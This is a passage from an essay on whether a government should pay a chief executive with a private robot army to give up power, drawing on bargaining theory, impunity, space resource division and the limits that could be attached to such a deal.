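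The chief executive could likewise argue that he built his robots legally and that the government is buying his property. The government could reply that no private citizen is entitled to command an army, so he is selling something he never had a right to, however likely he was to use it. *extortion and trade negotiations* suggests that choosing a default matters more than choosing exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. A law stating who may command what, passed before anyone has such an army, would make a later demand for payment much easier to recognise as extortion.

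The bargain is closest to a trade when the government makes the same offer to everyone in certain posts, before anyone makes a threat, and pays them to give up powers they lawfully hold. It is extortion if a man surrounds the capital with drones and then demands payment. Paying him might still be the least bad choice, but it would encourage imitators far more than an early offer would. Even an early offer could be bad for the public if its negotiators share the benefits among themselves. Elhauge makes a similar point about blackmail, where both parties may prefer a deal that harms outsiders by hiding information from them.

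### Victims and people who never threatened anyone

A nurse who has never threatened anybody might receive one eight-billionth of the world's wealth while a man with a drone army receives a millionth, 8,000 times as much. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) accepts that bargains of this kind offend the belief that everyone deserves an equal say. Tomasik dislikes giving the powerful more but sees no way around it, because nobody will accept a compromise that gives them less than they expect from fighting.

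In one of Tomasik's examples, one group wants to preserve wild ecosystems as they are and another wants to end the suffering of the animals in them. If the preservationists have an 80% chance of winning a fight for control, a fight is worth 80 points out of 100 to them and 20 to their opponents. Nash bargaining gives the preservationists about 88 points and their opponents about 34. Both groups gain, the weaker by 14 points and the stronger by 8, because each gives way on what it cares about least. The weaker group still ends up with far less than the stronger one, but it would have even less if it insisted on equality and had to fight.

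This defence may satisfy the nurse if she would otherwise have lived under a dictator, but it is a much worse answer to someone whose family the ruler has already killed. Refusing a peaceful handover for the sake of justice may lead to many more deaths. But impunity can also lead to deaths, since Krcmaric's comparison of rulers before and after 1998 suggests that fear of prosecution may deter some atrocities. For example, if a deal lowers the chance of a coup that would kill a million people from 20% to 10%, it saves 100,000 lives on average. If, by setting an example, it raises the chance of an equally deadly coup elsewhere by more than 10 percentage points, it causes more deaths than it prevents. Nobody can estimate that increase well, which is a good reason to make offers before anyone has died.

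If there are already victims, the government can decide on the money and the pardon separately. A satiable ruler would hardly notice if a court gave half his share to the people he had harmed, since half a millionth of everything is still worth 99.8% as much to him as owning all of it. He would care much more about going to prison, so to avoid it he might agree to pay heavy compensation and publicly admit what he did. His victims may reasonably think that he is still comfortable and has paid them with money he should never have had.

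An equal share for every living person avoids most of these objections, because nobody has to threaten anyone to get it. It could also satisfy some power-holders. The table shows the strongest position from which a power-holder would still prefer an equal share to a coup, depending on how much he would need to own to be half as satisfied as he would be owning everything. It assumes that there are about 8 billion people and that he is 90% confident of receiving his share.

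| Resources that give him half the satisfaction of owning everything | What an equal share is worth to him | Highest chance of a successful coup at which he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billionths | 1% of everything | 1% |
| 1 billionth | 11% | 10% |
| 0.1 billionths | 56% | 50% |
| 0.01 billionths | 93% | 83% |

If a ruler's wants stay the same size, each tenfold increase in total wealth moves him down one row in the table. Enough growth could therefore make a special payment unnecessary for people whose wants have a limit. It would not help with a ruler who wants to collect galaxies or outrank his neighbours, and a ruler who is close to victory may not wait for the growth.

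Forethought's essay on moral public goods gives another argument for spreading resources widely. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values the simulations a thousand times as much as the civilisations, so acting alone, they all choose simulations. If they all agree to fund civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousandfold gain. A dictator who owned all the galaxies would have nobody to make this agreement with.

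The gain depends on whether people can coordinate. Each owner would rather fund his own simulations and let the others pay for the civilisations, so Forethought expects the agreement to need a government that can collect taxes. Without one, spreading resources widely can even reduce spending on shared goods, because a single owner may satisfy his private wants and have plenty left over, while millions of separate owners are still satisfying theirs. A guaranteed share should therefore be protected from confiscation but subject to the same taxes as everyone else's, since a satiable ruler would lose very little by paying them.

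### What a small share could contain

The smallest fraction in these calculations is a billionth, but a billionth of the 10^18 to 10^20 stars that humanity might reach is still 1 billion to 100 billion stars. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics who controlled only 1% of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. It adds that this does not justify taking all power from fanatics regardless of the consequences, since the attempt could itself start a war.

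Advanced technology could let an owner fill his territory with digital minds and make them suffer, out of cruelty or because suffering made them more productive. Other people might be unable or unwilling to stop him. Althaus and his co-authors think defence may be much easier than attack in space, and that outsiders may care too little about distant minds or doubt that digital minds can feel anything. They note North Korea has deterred intervention with an economy of only about $30 billion.

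How bad suffering inside a share would be depends on how one weighs suffering against happiness. For someone who thinks suffering matters a thousand times as much as an equal amount of happiness, filling a millionth of the universe with suffering would cancel out filling a thousandth of it with happiness. That person should worry more about what happens inside a share than about its size.

The obvious remedy is to give the chief executive property instead of sovereignty, so that other people's laws still apply on that property. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that the most important rule in any constitution for space would be a ban on deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being. A deal could also ban building weapons and give inspectors the right to visit.

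These limits would probably matter little to a selfish ruler. Suppose they remove 10% of the value of his share. If he has an even chance of seizing power and 90% trust in the promise, the smallest share he would accept rises from 1.25 to about 1.6 billionths. He would refuse every share only if the limits removed more than 44% of its value. A sadist might value his share that much less if he couldn't use it to hurt people. If he refused a million times more wealth than he needs for that reason, the government would have good reason not to rely on a deal with him.

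Inspections could be a greater obstacle, because a ruler who has given up his weapons may fear that the inspectors are there to prepare his arrest. If inspections lower his trust from 90% to 80%, his minimum share rises to about 1.7 billionths. If his chance of winning is 85%, that loss of trust makes him refuse the deal altogether. He would have less to fear from an inspector who came from a neutral body and had authority to look only for weapons and cruelty.

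Checking is much harder over long distances. Our galaxy belongs to a supercluster about 110 million light-years across. Tomasik calculates that a message from its edge would take 55 million years to reach the centre, and asks what would stop a distant galaxy from destroying its inspectors. He suggests that every region have a mixed population, so that each group can watch the others locally. Keeping the whole share near Earth would be simpler for a chief executive who wants houses and a long life.

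Others could also let him do as he likes and then compensate him for not being cruel. In Tomasik's example, people who care most about suffering give up stars so that others will use computer programs that don't suffer, even if those programs are slightly less efficient. That could work when the owner has no wish to cause suffering. But it would also give him a reason to threaten suffering so that he is compensated for preventing it, as Alice does with Bob's animals. Banning cruelty in the original contract avoids this problem.

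### Who can promise the future

An American president represents about 4% of the people now alive and none of those who will live later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids countries from claiming any part of space as their territory. A president who promised the chief executive a billionth of everything would give away resources that belong to other people or to nobody.

The government could avoid part of the problem by promising only a portion of what it will own or collect in taxes. If the United States ended up with 4% of all resources, it could deliver a billionth of the total by giving up 25 billionths of its own. If several countries shared the payment, each would give up less and the promise would be harder to break. This approach would not work for someone who demands 56% of everything, because no state could honestly promise that much.

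Future people cannot consent to either the deal or its alternative. If the government refuses to deal and the chief executive wins, he will decide what they inherit. A small payment that prevents this seems easy to justify to them. A permanent veto or a hereditary seat in government would be much harder to justify, because it takes away some of their power to correct mistakes. In Chile, voters lived for many years with protections that a former ruler had written for himself and his allies.

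Wider consent would make the deal fairer. Althaus and his co-authors describe giving every living person equal representation as a natural starting point for decisions about humanity's long-term future. But they note that some participants may want to use their influence to end everyone else's freedom, and that people have to decide whom to include before the deliberation starts. A special deal for the chief executive settles a small part of that question in advance by giving one man a claim that the others never discussed.

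A treaty or a popular vote would also make the promise more believable, because later politicians would find it harder to claim that nobody had the right to make it. But a vote takes time, and voters may reject the deal, as Colombians narrowly rejected the first agreement with the FARC. In the meantime, the government could pay the chief executive from its own budget and leave any claim on space until more countries agree. He would have to trust that they eventually will, unless the earthly payment alone is enough for him. It probably would be if his wants are satiable, at least until the economy has grown enough to offer him much better things.

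The world can also wait only so long to divide space. Tomasik argues that this is easiest before the first probes leave, because afterwards groups in different galaxies may change their values and lose the ability to check one another. So the people best able to divide space are a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of everyone the division will affect.

### When every galaxy counts

To most people, losing a billionth of the universe is no loss at all. To someone with linear preferences who wants as many happy minds as possible, it could mean a whole galaxy of them that will never exist. Such a person can still compare the loss with the risk it removes. A deal that gives away a fraction s of everything is worth making if

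Δ · L > s

where Δ is the reduction in the chance of a seizure of power, and L is the fraction of the future's value that a seizure would destroy.

If a dictator would waste 90% of the future's value, giving up a millionth of that value is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a dictatorship by slightly more than one in a million. Someone who expects the dictator to reflect wisely and waste only 10% should still make that trade if the chance falls by more than one in 100,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a reason to expect a larger loss. When only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them has the right moral views, so there may be nobody to promote those views through trade.

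The comparison changes if the chief executive also has linear preferences. With an even chance of winning and 90% trust in the promise, he demands at least 56% of everything. There is a 90% chance that the others will hand it over, so they lose 50% on average. They would also lose at most 50% on average from his coup, so they gain nothing from the deal. Tomasik notes the same result for two groups, one that wants to turn the universe into paperclips and one that wants to turn it into staples. If neither can use what the other makes, splitting the universe in proportion to their chances of winning is no better for them than gambling for all of it. A deal could still help if fighting would destroy much of what both sides want, or if they wanted different kinds of resources, such as planets for one and stars for the other.

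When a chief executive is satiable, his share is so small that the payment's effect on other people's behaviour easily matters more. Suppose that giving him a millionth of the future's value encourages imitators and raises the chance of a later seizure by one percentage point. If a seizure would waste 90% of that value, the expected loss is about 9,000 times his share. Someone with linear values could reasonably offer him a thousand times what he asked for if he would then accept terms that discouraged imitators.
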